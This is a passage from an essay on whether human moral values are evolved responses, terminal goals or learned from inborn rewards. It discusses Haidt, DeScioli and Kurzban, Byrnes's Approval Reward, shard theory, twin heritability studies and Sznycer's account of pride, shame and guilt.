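We can distinguish them with the same test as for the blue-shooting robot, by changing the circumstances. Someone pursuing a goal finds new means when the old ones fail, whereas a response continues unchanged. In a standard example from the study of animal behaviour, a greylag goose uses her bill to roll a stray egg back to her nest. If an experimenter removes the egg once she has started, she often keeps drawing her bill towards the nest with nothing under it, instead of looking for the egg as she would if she were trying to recover it.

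Human guilt sometimes resembles this. A careful driver hits a child who ran out from between parked cars. After going over the accident many times with other people, he is convinced that he could not have prevented it. He may still feel guilty for years, even though acting on the guilt won't help the child and he has no fault to correct.

His case supports the idea that guilt is a response that continues even when the reason for it is absent, but it is awkward for the claim that feelings produce moral judgements. The driver feels guilty but judges that he did nothing wrong. If his guilt had produced his judgement, he would blame himself. To show that moral judgement is an executed adaptation, we have to test the judgement itself, by asking whether people still condemn an act after learning that none of their objections to it apply. Psychologists have studied this as moral dumbfounding.

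As with utility functions, we have to specify the goal before looking at the behaviour. People who want criminals punished often still want it after hearing of a painless and cheaper way to prevent crime. They are sticking to a means that has become unnecessary if their goal was to reduce crime, but they are pursuing their goal perfectly well if it was for wrongdoers to suffer.

### How feelings might produce judgements

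The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, set out in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), is the best-known account of how moral judgement could come from something like a triggered feeling. In this model, someone hears of an act and immediately senses that it is wrong, without being aware of having weighed anything. If asked why, she looks for reasons that support the verdict she already has. Her reasons may then affect her listener, mainly by prompting a new intuition in him, and her disapproval alone may also affect him. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict against their first intuition, or change the intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but he thought this was rare.

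Haidt's model describes how judgement works now, and one could accept it without any view about evolution. Haidt thought that both evolution and culture shape the intuitions. But if he is right, judging an act wrong seems much like tasting something sweet.

In one experiment in support of the model, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on reading an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. They then read short descriptions of misdeeds, and condemned them more severely when the description included their word. Some even found fault with a student who had only tried to choose discussion topics that would interest everyone. In that case the disgust seems to have created a moral objection where the description gave no grounds for one. Most people, however, did not condemn him. Landy and Goodwin (2015) later pooled studies that had induced disgust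 by such means as bad smells and film clips, and found that it made moral judgements only slightly harsher. Even this effect vanished once they allowed for unpublished negative results. Guilt, anger and other feelings about the act itself may matter far more than unrelated disgust, but such experiments don't establish that feelings produce most moral judgements.

In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban propose that moral judgement evolved to help bystanders choose sides in other people's disputes. They doubt that it evolved to support helping. If two herders quarrel over a goat in front of twenty neighbours and everyone backs the stronger man, the fight is short, but he can then take whatever he likes. If the neighbours back their friends instead, the village may split ten against ten and many people will get hurt. The neighbours can avoid both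 outcomes if they all side against whoever broke a rule that everybody knows. What a man did is public and does not depend on who his friends are, so each neighbour can use their own moral judgement to predict which side the others will take.

This would explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody and lies that turned out well. Reciprocity does not explain these cases, because there is no cheated partner to get angry, but a rule can coordinate bystanders whether or not it benefits anyone. The same mechanism could lead one village to condemn charging interest and another to condemn eating pork, so it cannot be directed at any particular outcome in the world. The conclusion that moral judgement has no fixed objective therefore follows more directly from DeScioli and Kurzban's account than from Trivers's.

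Coordination alone doesn't explain why most societies forbid unprovoked killing and theft within the group, since any public rule would serve that purpose. This suggests that people also care about what the rules do. The account also has trouble with real disputes, in which people often side with their friends and find a moral reason afterwards. And although it supports the conclusion of the evolutionary argument, it doesn't fit well with the premise that judgement comes from feeling, because a judgement could show bystanders which side to take without any feeling behind it.

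### Whether values add anything to the explanation

The essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* attempts a shorter argument for this conclusion. It argues that once we know what selection did, we can explain moral conduct without supposing that people value it. It starts from a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. Omega, a being that predicts behaviour perfectly, finds a traveller dying in the desert and will rescue him only if it predicts that he will afterwards give it one cent. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so someone who acts only for future benefits would keep the cent. Omega would predict this and leave him to die, so the only travellers who get out of the desert are those who pay.

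We could explain why a survivor pays by saying that his utility function gives some weight to Omega's having the cent, or by saying that he cares only about himself but makes decisions in a way that can get him through the desert. Both explanations predict that he pays. The essay argues for the second, because both must assume a suitable way of deciding, and the first also assumes that he cares about Omega. It then treats natural selection as Omega. Parents whose way of deciding did not lead them to look after their children left few descendants, so we need not suppose that parents give their children's welfare any weight of its own. The essay adds that this is not meant as an insult to parents, who would behave the same under either explanation.

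The first commenter on the essay replied that selection more probably changed what we want rather than how we decide. On this view, people evolved a dislike of breaking promises, along with body language that makes them bad liars. The hitchhiker promises to pay, an ordinary driver sees that he means it, and the hitchhiker pays because he would rather lose the money than break his word. This is close to Frank's account of commitment, but here keeping a promise is one of the things the hitchhiker wants.

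The commenter's explanation seems at least as simple. If selection can filter ways of deciding, it can also filter desires, so assuming that a parent cares about her child adds no more than assuming that she has a special way of deciding. The essay also keeps the parent's concern for herself as a terminal value without explaining why it should be the only one. The two explanations also stop being equivalent if we look at more behaviour. A mother whose child has a rare disease may learn some immunology, move to another country and persuade a company to start a trial, none of which her ancestors did. A way of deciding flexible enough to produce all this would have to track whether the child is getting better and choose actions accordingly, and it is hard to see how that differs from caring about the child.

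### Values and errors

Phil Goetz reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that even if people have values, we have no method for telling them apart from mistakes. In *Human errors, human values* he recalls telling readers that people value punishing criminals, and not only preventing crime. Most replied that the desire to punish is an error, because it evolved to reduce crime and, now that we know this, we can reduce crime in better ways. But the desire for sex evolved to produce children, which we can now do with much less effort than "going out to bars every evening for ten years", and hardly anyone concludes that wanting sex is an error.

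Goetz develops the point in a longer essay, *Ethics is not geometry*. A moth may find its way at night by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and so end up circling a lamp. Goetz asks whether the moth believes that the lamp is the moon or is doing what moths prefer to do. He also tells an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who paced up and down while lecturing on conditioning. His students looked interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of term he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, but he had not noticed this when they asked him why. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the corner or a preference for attentive students.

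It also doesn't help to define our real preferences as whatever our bodies are built to enjoy, regardless of its evolutionary purpose. By that standard, he points out, a fear of snakes would be a value to preserve even in a world full of friendly robotic snakes. He concludes that a value consists of knowledge, ways of thinking and an environment taken together, and that there are no "true, foundational" preferences underneath.

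A commenter on the shorter essay suggested looking for pairs of cases that we believe are exactly alike. If our intuitions about them differ, at least one intuition must be mistaken. For example, nobody who thought about it would give different answers about a runaway tram and a runaway underground train. This method catches some errors, but it doesn't show which intuition to give up. As the commenter admits, we also have to decide when a likeness should outweigh an intuition. Most people, unlike utilitarians, see an important difference between diverting a tram so that it kills one person instead of five and pushing a man in front of it to save the five.

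The test for telling goals from responses also works better than Goetz allows. We can tell the professor what his students did. If he laughs and goes back to pacing, or stays in the corner only while it keeps this class awake, we have learned something about what he wants. We can't test a moth this way, because we can't explain anything to it. People who use contraception already know what sex evolved for, and their desire for it is unchanged. Some people lose their enthusiasm for punishment when they learn why the urge to punish evolved, while others keep it, and it is hard to say what the second group is mistaken about. Goetz is right that we cannot tell from what a desire evolved for whether it is a value or an error, but we may be able to tell from how people respond when they learn what caused it.

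### Judging without guilt, and against feeling

In *Guilt-Free Morality* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that guilt is not essential to morality. A person can have moral principles, live by them and recognise that she did something wrong, with no tendency to feel guilty. She might apologise to a colleague whose idea she took credit for, correct the record and take more care in future, all without feeling guilty. If such people exist, moral judgement cannot simply be a guilt response.

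Defenders of the evolutionary view can reply that guilt is only one of the evolved responses. She may get angry when others steal ideas, or admire people who share credit, or she may have learned her principles as a child from people who did feel guilt. But if she has none of these feelings and still judges, defenders have to say that the judgement itself is the evolved response, perhaps produced by a system for learning and following norms like the one Kelly describes. That may be true, but they would then have to give up the premise that feelings produce moral judgements, and the comparison with sweetness that made the view easy to understand. Harman's objection seriously weakens the version based on guilt. It does less damage to the side-taking account, because that account does not depend on guilt.

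The other objection is that people sometimes reason their way to moral judgements that conflict with their feelings. Someone brought up to find homosexuality disgusting thinks about it, decides that it wrongs nobody and stops condemning it, often well before the disgust fades. Haidt's model allows for this, but the more often it happens, the less of moral judgement the model explains. A defender could add, following Hume, that reasoning moves people only by setting one feeling against another, such as sympathy against disgust.

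To call an intuition unreliable, we need some idea of what a good judgement would be. Huppert (2015) argues in *Origins of Moral Relevance* that this idea may come from the same psychological processes as the intuition. He thinks the features that supposedly discredit moral judgements are among the origins of our most basic moral beliefs. If so, a person who reasons her way out of one intuition is relying on other intuitions.

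Moral reasoning may need feelings to start from, but it can still give a person something more like an objective than a trigger. Suppose a man gives up meat because an argument convinces him that animals suffer on farms. If he then happily eats meat grown from cells in a factory, he is pursuing the aim of sparing animals by a new means, much as a goal-seeker would. If he finds that he can't eat it, although he sees nothing wrong with it, the argument has left him with a response that continues even when the reason for it is absent. Both presumably happen, sometimes in the same person.

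### The guilty finder again

Someone finds a wallet whose contents are worth 5 to the owner. If returning it would set the finder back by 2, and the chance of his ever needing the owner's help is 0.1, he would lose more by returning it than he could expect to gain. If he returns it anyway and feels proud, he is doing what would have benefited his ancestors, who lived among people they would see again. If he keeps it, he feels the guilt that used to push people to make amends with someone they needed. On DeScioli and Kurzban's account, he senses which side bystanders would take if there were any. Pinker's notes quote the journalist H. L. Mencken's remark that conscience is the inner voice warning us that someone might be looking.

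Suppose that after a bad month he posts the owner the full amount, anonymously, and feels much better. The owner has no idea who he is, so the payment cannot mend a relationship between them. He feels relief without the benefit for which selection favoured making amends, as we would expect of an executed adaptation. But he would also feel relieved if he had only wanted the owner not to lose by it. We could test between these explanations by telling him, before he pays, that a friend of the owner has already replaced the money. If he wanted only to undo the owner's loss, he should then feel fine. If he still feels that he has to pay, something other than the owner's loss is bothering him.

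Finally, suppose he learns that the wallet was a prop left behind by a film crew who had no further use for it. His guilt would probably disappear at once, because it was triggered by the belief that he had taken something that belonged to someone else and had no right to keep it, not by the sight of a wallet. That belief is already close to a moral judgement, so in this case at least, the judgement seems to have produced the guilt rather than the other way around.

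His ancestors had no wallets, bank cards or postal addresses, so selection cannot have prepared a response specifically to them. Some people who would never keep a stranger's wallet feel no guilt when they download a stranger's film without paying. An evolved capacity for guilt doesn't explain why they feel it about one and not the other. The explanation for that difference has to come from what happened to them during their own lives.

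## The case that values are learned from inborn rewards

On the third account of moral conduct, evolution gave human beings a set of rewards, and each person builds values from them over a lifetime. For example, people who would never keep a stranger's wallet but download films without paying probably learned the difference while growing up. Their parents told them off for taking other children's toys, while their friends swapped films and saw nothing wrong with it.

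A reward here is a signal in the brain that something has gone well or badly. Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation for AI safety, explains in *Social drives 1* (2025) that eating cheese produces reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. A learned value is the worth a brain attaches to an act or outcome because of past rewards.

Rewards such as the pleasure of sweetness can steer people, without their knowing it, towards what helped their ancestors reproduce. A reward need not have any obvious connection with reproduction. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which agents could not improve their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward system still rewarded simple behaviours during that half, because the agents would later need to combine them into useful ones.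 Sotala thinks this may be why children enjoy play and exploration for their own sake.

### From praise to value

The simplest rule for learning from rewards is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward that came and the reward the learner expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much one surprise changes the value. Suppose sharing has a value of 0 for a small child, her father's praise gives her a reward of 1 each time she shares, and her learning rate is 0.5:

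- After the first time, the value is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- After the second, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.
- After the third, it is 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875.

The praise surprises her less each time and so adds less to the value. By now sharing attracts her before anyone has said anything, and she will share at a friend's house where nobody praises her. If the reward there is 0, the value falls to about 0.44 after she shares once, then to 0.22 and 0.11, so on these numbers it outlasts the praise only briefly. With a learning rate of 0.1, she would need about twenty rounds of praise to reach the same starting value, but it would still be about 0.64 after she had shared three times without praise.

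Aversions can last much longer. If her father scolds her for taking toys, taking them acquires a negative value and she stops. She then never finds out whether anyone would still scold her, so nothing corrects the value.

Some evidence suggests that brains learn in roughly this way. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine. The cells fired when the monkeys unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal meant juice was coming, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice, and they fired less than usual if the juice failed to arrive. This pattern of firing matches the surprise in the formula. The study doesn't show that people learn honesty from praise in the same way.

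The rule also does not easily explain why adults go on sharing for decades after their parents have stopped praising them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, reproduced this problem with a simulated learner that moves around a grid of 25 squares. It loses 0.045 points of reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, since it still loses points for moving and no longer gains any for arriving. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another learner an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied the predicted reward once the caregiver had gone. This learner did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

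The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar situations. A learner that had practised on grids with one obstacle kept improving on grids with five, without a caregiver present. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached its goal, and the learner came to value moving a boulder out of that player's way. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner went round in loops that earned it internal reward and reached the green square less often. Similarly, a child might learn that saying sorry pleases adults and get very good at apologising, but keep snatching toys.

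These learners were computer programs, so the experiment shows one way to make values last, but it doesn't show that children use it. The internal network learns only from the caregiver's rewards, so nothing can change it after the caregiver leaves. But children keep learning, and we still need to explain why they don't learn that nobody is praising them any more.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes answers that the reward never entirely stops, because people can produce it by imagining things. He proposes that human beings have an inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that fires when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them. If that person seems displeased, they get a punishment instead.

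Byrnes explains the role of imagination with the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector that responds to the sight of a big spider, but they can't build one for a spider that has just gone behind the sofa. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, a frightened person could solve the problem by closing her eyes. He suggests that the brain learns to predict its own inborn reactions from whatever the person is thinking about, and that these predictions alone can trigger those reactions. People can therefore get rewards just by thinking, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

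Approval works the same way. A girl who admires her older cousin enjoys pleasing him, and later she enjoys picturing how pleased he would be. Imagined approval is a weaker reward than real approval, but she can have it whenever she likes. Byrnes suspects that many people give themselves a little of it thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is often what we mean by pride.

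This would explain both why people follow norms and whose norms they follow. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because they want the seventeen-year-olds' approval. Someone who proudly rejects convention may be following the norms of a different group or of characters in a film.

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain which desires people identify with. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking by himself. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors and make fun of bookish ones, he will probably see walking as something he truly wants and reading as a bad habit. With bookish friends, he would probably see them the other way round. Byrnes thinks this happens because when people think about themselves, they usually also think a little about how they look to others. The man therefore feels good when he thinks of himself as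 having a desire that others admire, and he will use willpower to act on it and be glad to have more of it.

If Byrnes is right, reflective endorsement is less independent of evolved motives than it may seem. A person who asks himself which of his desires he stands by is partly asking what the people he admires would think. Byrnes does not claim that social approval alone decides the answer, and someone might endorse a desire for other reasons. But even if a person still approves of honesty after long reflection, other people may still be influencing his approval.

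We can see why selection would have made approval rewarding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people can learn from approval and disapproval with less risk and effort than from experience. A child can learn from an angry parent that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the soil, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can show disapproval while the farmer is still using a bad technique. Approval also had value apart from what it taught, because people who moved from place to place and owned little depended on their reputation for help.

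This works only if learners can trust those who approve and disapprove. The paper argues that early humans' interests were often close enough for such trust, since a father has no reason to teach his son to farm badly. Approval could then spread norms before people had evolved any ability specifically for learning them. This idea is somewhat similar to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's work on general-purpose learning.

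The brain circuit behind Approval Reward remains a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that it consists of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that it also produces compassion and spite. He is confident that people have inborn detectors for human faces and voices, and that learning lets just thinking of a person trigger the same reaction. He calls his account of the circuit itself speculative and at best oversimplified. The main support for Approval Reward is therefore that it would explain much familiar behaviour. Some of that behaviour has other explanations, since people also have practical reasons to want their friends to think well of them.

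### Punishing harmless violations

It is less clear why a desire for approval would make people punish others for breaking norms, as one of Byrnes's readers objected. If people already know that those who value honesty get angry at liars, then getting angry at a liar shows that you value honesty and wins you approval. But if nobody had ever punished a liar, nobody would expect approval for doing so, so a desire for approval could not have started the practice. Sympathy for victims might have started it for harmful acts, but that would not explain why people also punish those who wear the wrong clothes.

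Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. First, people get angry at each other for reasons unrelated to norms. If Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi and their parents will buy only one, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice may start treating her as an enemy. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people who get angry about something usually dislike it. Second, people can use this to win approval from those they admire. Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol mocks Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will conclude that Carol loves baggy jeans too. Carol expects this, and the thought of Doris's approval makes mocking Ella attractive.

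The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how the brain comes to treat someone as a friend or an enemy, which Byrnes had admitted he hadn't worked out. But his explanation does make a different prediction from DeScioli and Kurzban's theory that moral judgement helps bystanders choose the same side. If Carol condemns tight jeans to please Doris, she should lose interest in condemning them once she stops admiring Doris. If she is siding with everyone else against a rule-breaker, her opinion of Doris should matter much less.

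### Feelings attached to concepts

The child in the example learned to value sharing, but many adult values are more abstract. Sotala proposes that values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards. The brain records a concept's value at least partly through affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with a thought. If the child forms a concept of generosity that covers sharing sweets, lending toys and giving up a seat, the good feeling can attach to the whole concept. She may then enjoy giving up her seat on a bus even though nobody has ever praised her for it.

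To do this job, affect has to change with a person's needs and spread from one thing to another. Sotala gives evidence that it does both. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but when short of salt they start wanting them, even before they have tasted them in that condition. A man who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, later get anxious about any occasion on which someone might invite him there, and eventually avoid those occasions too. Sotala compares this spread to the way a learning program passes value back from a situation to the ones that lead to it.

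He distinguishes intrinsic values, which people would keep even if the original source of reward disappeared, from instrumental ones, which would lose their appeal. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks people promptly unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. On his view, if a woman still cares about generosity long after her parents stopped praising her for it, some other reward must be sustaining the desire, and imagined approval is an obvious candidate. It would be hard to show which of them is right, because we can't stop her from imagining what people would think.

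Sotala acknowledges that his proposal is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as when an addict who wants to quit takes the drug. The brain's systems for wanting and liking are partly separate, so an addict can want a drug intensely while hardly enjoying it. Sotala ties values mainly to liking because he thinks what we enjoy matters more to us than what we merely feel driven to do, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

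Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, holds that a person's values consist of many learned influences on his decisions, with no single objective behind them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts grow into a "shard", an influence that becomes active in certain contexts. On this theory, how kind a person is on a given day may depend on which shards his surroundings have activated.

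### What genes can specify

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot write most values directly into the brain. He compares the genome to engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will eventually learn a concept of a tree, but the engineers can't know in advance where in its network the concept will be or what form it will take, so they can't write code before training that detects when the AI is thinking about trees. Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty, because people probably learn their concepts from scratch and different brains store them differently. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death or about cheating on a partner.

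Genes can wire circuits to signals from the senses, because these reach the brain at predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could specify a circuit that detects cute faces from visual signals and produces a reward. But if he is right, selection could not have wired guilt directly to the idea of keeping someone else's property. It could at most have supplied simpler reactions, such as one to an angry face, which people would have to learn to connect with theft.

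Perhaps every brain ends up storing its concept of a person in roughly the same place, where an inborn circuit could connect to it. Turner replies that people blind from birth have brains with a very different layout. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, so if caring about others depended on that circuit, people born blind should have lost something important. Genes might instead encode a few rough templates of a thing and connect a reward to whichever brain cells respond to them most strongly.

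A critic of Turner's essay suggested a third possibility. Old parts of the brain already responded to danger before the cortex evolved, and the cortex learns to predict their responses, so merely thinking about a menacing armed stranger can set off the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. His subjective estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events had been about 8 per cent, and he later lowered it to 3 per cent. The critic's mechanism resembles the one Byrnes uses to explain how a person can react to an unseen spider. Turner's argument therefore leaves genes considerable influence over what people feel about abstract ideas, provided that the influence works through learning.

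### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *The heritability of human values* (2022), objects that shard theory makes the mind too much of a blank slate. He points out that genes build hearts and retinas without locating them in the finished body, and sees no reason they could not build values too. But Turner's difficulty is how a circuit built by genes could connect to a concept that each person has to learn, which is not a problem for hearts and retinas.

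Miller's evidence from twins is harder to dismiss. The heritability of a trait is a ratio:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences ÷ total variation in the trait

Researchers can estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with non-identical ones, who share fewer of their genes. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Another analysis found a heritability of about 0.40 for the five main personality traits. Miller considers these traits closely connected with values because agreeable people, for instance, value compassion more. He adds that heritability often rises between childhood and adulthood, and argues that it should fall if people gradually acquired their values from experience.

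Heritability measures differences between people, however, so we can learn little from it about how any one person came to have a trait. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have fewer lost one through accident or illness. The heritability of leg number is therefore close to zero, even though genes control how legs develop. Surfing could be quite heritable if genes affect balance and boldness, even though every surfer had to learn it.

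In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes argued that his view predicts that heritability rises with age. If people inherit somewhat different rewards, they will gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. For example, someone might inherit rewards that would make authoritarian politics appealing, but never hear an authoritarian argument as a child. She will probably hear some as an adult, and may be persuaded. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what sort of inborn reward could have this effect. Pope guessed that genes account for about half the variation in people's values, and said that shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability. The twin studies therefore neither support the theory nor count much against it.

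They are harder to reconcile with the idea that values come from parents' praise. Miller reports that growing up in the same family usually has a negligible effect on adult traits. If parents shaped their children's values by praising different things, children who grew up together should have more similar values than their genes would explain. One possible answer is that nearly all parents praise sharing and punish stealing. Praise could then explain why most people value sharing, but not why some value it more than others. Parents may also matter less than friends, as we would expect if teenagers mainly want the approval of slightly older teenagers.

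Family influence can also be strong and then fade. *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time* (Hatemi et al., 2009) found that upbringing accounted for much of the similarity between twins' political attitudes in childhood and adolescence. Genetic influence appeared in the early twenties, among those who had left home.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

A child can value sharing without thinking about its results, because the learning rule attaches value to the act itself. She could also decide by picturing what would happen if she shared and how good that would be, as the brother did when he considered giving his sister penicillin. AI researchers call the first method "model-free" and the second "model-based", because only the second requires a model of how the world works. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett both use this distinction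 to explain moral judgement, in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) and *Models of Morality* (2013) respectively.

The two kinds of value respond differently to new information. If the child learns that her friend is allergic to nuts, picturing the outcome will immediately put her off sharing her peanuts. But the value she attaches to the act of sharing will change only after sharing has gone badly, perhaps several times, so she may still feel some urge to offer the peanuts.

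Researchers have tested for this difference in rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing by pairing it with sickness, and then see whether the rat still presses when no food comes. After a little training, rats press much less, so they had been pressing to get the food. After a lot of training, they often keep pressing. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed in five experiments to produce this effect of long training in people, so much-repeated human behaviour may not turn into habit in the same way.

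Cushman uses the distinction to explain why most people accept diverting the tram but not pushing a man in front of it. Since early childhood, nearly everyone has had bad results from pushing people, but usually not from pulling a switch. Pushing therefore feels wrong even to someone who can see that it would save more lives.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that people can find a harmful act aversive apart from its results. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt. Their blood vessels constricted, which the researchers took as a sign of aversion, more than those of people who watched the acts or made equally strenuous nonviolent movements. If the participants had reacted only to the thought of someone suffering, watching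 should have affected people about as much. In the same paper, people with stronger reactions of this kind were less willing to approve of harming someone in a moral dilemma.

The experiment does not show that the participants had learned their aversion. Crockett's account also includes inborn reactions to certain stimuli, and threatening a human face might trigger one. Presumably few participants had ever got into trouble for shooting anyone, but many must have for hitting, and an aversion to hitting could have spread to other violence. A bodily reaction is also different from a moral judgement, and the participants had no reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

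This complicates the test of whether someone is pursuing a goal or responding to a trigger. A response that continues after it no longer serves its purpose may come from natural selection, like the goose's egg-rolling, or from long practice, like the well-trained rat's lever-pressing. To tell which, we need to know about the person's past as well as their current behavior.

### Whether learned values are terminal

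On this account, what people value depends on which rewards they inherited, what happened to them and whom they admired, so they have no fixed objective. They pursue the things they have come to value, rather than reward itself. A child can want to share because of past rewards without thinking about those rewards. A person might also want a reward for its own sake, but that would be one desire among many.

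On this account, people have terminal values in the sense of basic desires. Byrnes says that a learned desire makes its object seem good "as an end in itself". The desire is still basic even if it would eventually disappear without reward. An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what it will achieve, so the brother stops wanting to give his sister penicillin as soon as he believes that it will harm her. But someone who has learned to care about honesty doesn't stop caring when she hears that nobody will praise her for it. Her desire may weaken over months of unrewarded honesty, but that is a change in what she wants for its own sake.

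It also allows for values that people endorse on reflection, though if Byrnes is right, other people's approval may do a good deal to shape them.

Suppose the person who finds the wallet grew up with parents who praised honesty and has friends who would be shocked if she kept it, but she knows that none of them will ever find out. Byrnes thinks she will still be somewhat reluctant to keep it, just as she would be uncomfortable sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if she knew it couldn't escape. If she returns the wallet, she can feel proud when she imagines what her friends would think. The effect may be small, and she may keep the wallet if she needs the money badly enough.

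If she has learned to value the act of returning things, or to dislike taking them, she might feel uneasy about pocketing a wallet she knows is a film prop, but she should feel no such unease if she cares only about what happens to the owner.

Now suppose that she keeps several wallets over the years and nobody ever finds out. If her guilt is an evolved response that needs no learning, it should return about as strongly each time, whereas if she learned it, it should weaken as she discovers that nothing bad happens. But she may never discover this, because she punishes herself each time she imagines her friends' disapproval. Her guilt might then persist however many wallets she keeps, and fade only when she makes friends who would have kept the money too.

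## Whether pride, shame and guilt show evolved design

If pride, shame and guilt evolved by natural selection, they should work in much the same way in societies that have had little contact with each other. They should also be well suited to the function that selection favoured them for. Evolutionary psychologists have tested both predictions over the past decade or so, and have much more evidence about pride and shame than about guilt.

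### What would count as evidence

Researchers can learn what the lens of the eye does by examining one, but they can't examine shame in the same way. They therefore start with a problem that our ancestors faced, work out what a mechanism would have to do to solve it, and check whether the emotion does those things. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019), calls a close match a "form–function fit".

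Sznycer et al. suggest that fear of predators should make a person listen for movement in the grass, look for escape routes and recall what she knows about dangerous animals, while suppressing sleep and courtship. Fear of losing a friend calls for other responses, such as remembering when she last let the friend down. They think these two fears may be separate emotions that share a name. The more of these details a theory predicts correctly, the harder it is to attribute the match to chance.

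Finding the same match in unrelated societies helps to rule out the possibility that one culture invented it, but the match could still be learned. People nearly everywhere cook their food, probably because cooking is so useful that every generation teaches it to the next, and hardly anyone thinks we have an instinct for it. The theory also doesn't require people everywhere to be proud of the same things, since a mechanism that responds to what the neighbours admire could make people proud of their cattle in one society and their publications in another.

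### What the emotions are supposed to do

Sznycer's theory begins with how much our ancestors needed help. One study found that 65 per cent of the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, had at some time been so ill or badly injured that others had to feed them. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, point out that these people would have died if their families and friends had not valued them enough to feed them.

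On this theory, pride draws people towards acts that will raise others' opinion of them. A hunter who chases an animal that is hard to catch may gain a reputation for skill as well as the meat. Because he looks forward to feeling proud, both the reputation and the meat influence his decision. Pride also leads people to advertise what they have done and to expect better treatment afterwards.

Shame makes the loss of other people's good opinion count. Suppose someone is thinking of eating a colleague's lunch. In purely selfish terms, it is worth doing if:

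benefit of the act > chance of discovery × cost of others' lower opinion

If a person could steal a lunch worth 3 to her, and a reputation for stealing would do her 10 worth of harm, then whether she gains by taking it depends on the chance of discovery. At 0.5, her expected loss is 5 and the lunch isn't worth taking. At 0.2, the expected loss is only 2. She doesn't need to do this sum if the thought of taking the lunch produces shame that matches the expected loss. Too little shame would get her into trouble, and too much would make her give up things worth having. Sznycer therefore predicts that shame will closely track how badly others would think of an act. Once others have found out, shame should limit the damage, for example by making her hide, apologise or accept a lower position.

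In Sznycer's view, guilt corrects a different error, giving too little weight to someone who matters. Suppose a woman counts a benefit to her friend as worth 0.3 of the same benefit to herself. She will not spend 2 to give the friend 5, since 0.3 × 5 is 1.5. But if the friend's welfare affects her own prospects so much that the weight should be 0.6, the help is worth 3 to her and she ought to give it. Guilt raises the weight, so she helps next time. Guilt should also correct her when she underestimates how much her friend needs something.

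In Trivers's and Frank's accounts, guilt keeps partners willing to cooperate. In Sznycer's, it should arise even if a neglected friend never notices, which is how he distinguishes it from shame. Someone who would feel only shame about an affair might have one and hide it, while someone who would also feel guilt might not have one.

### Comparing feelings with other people's opinions

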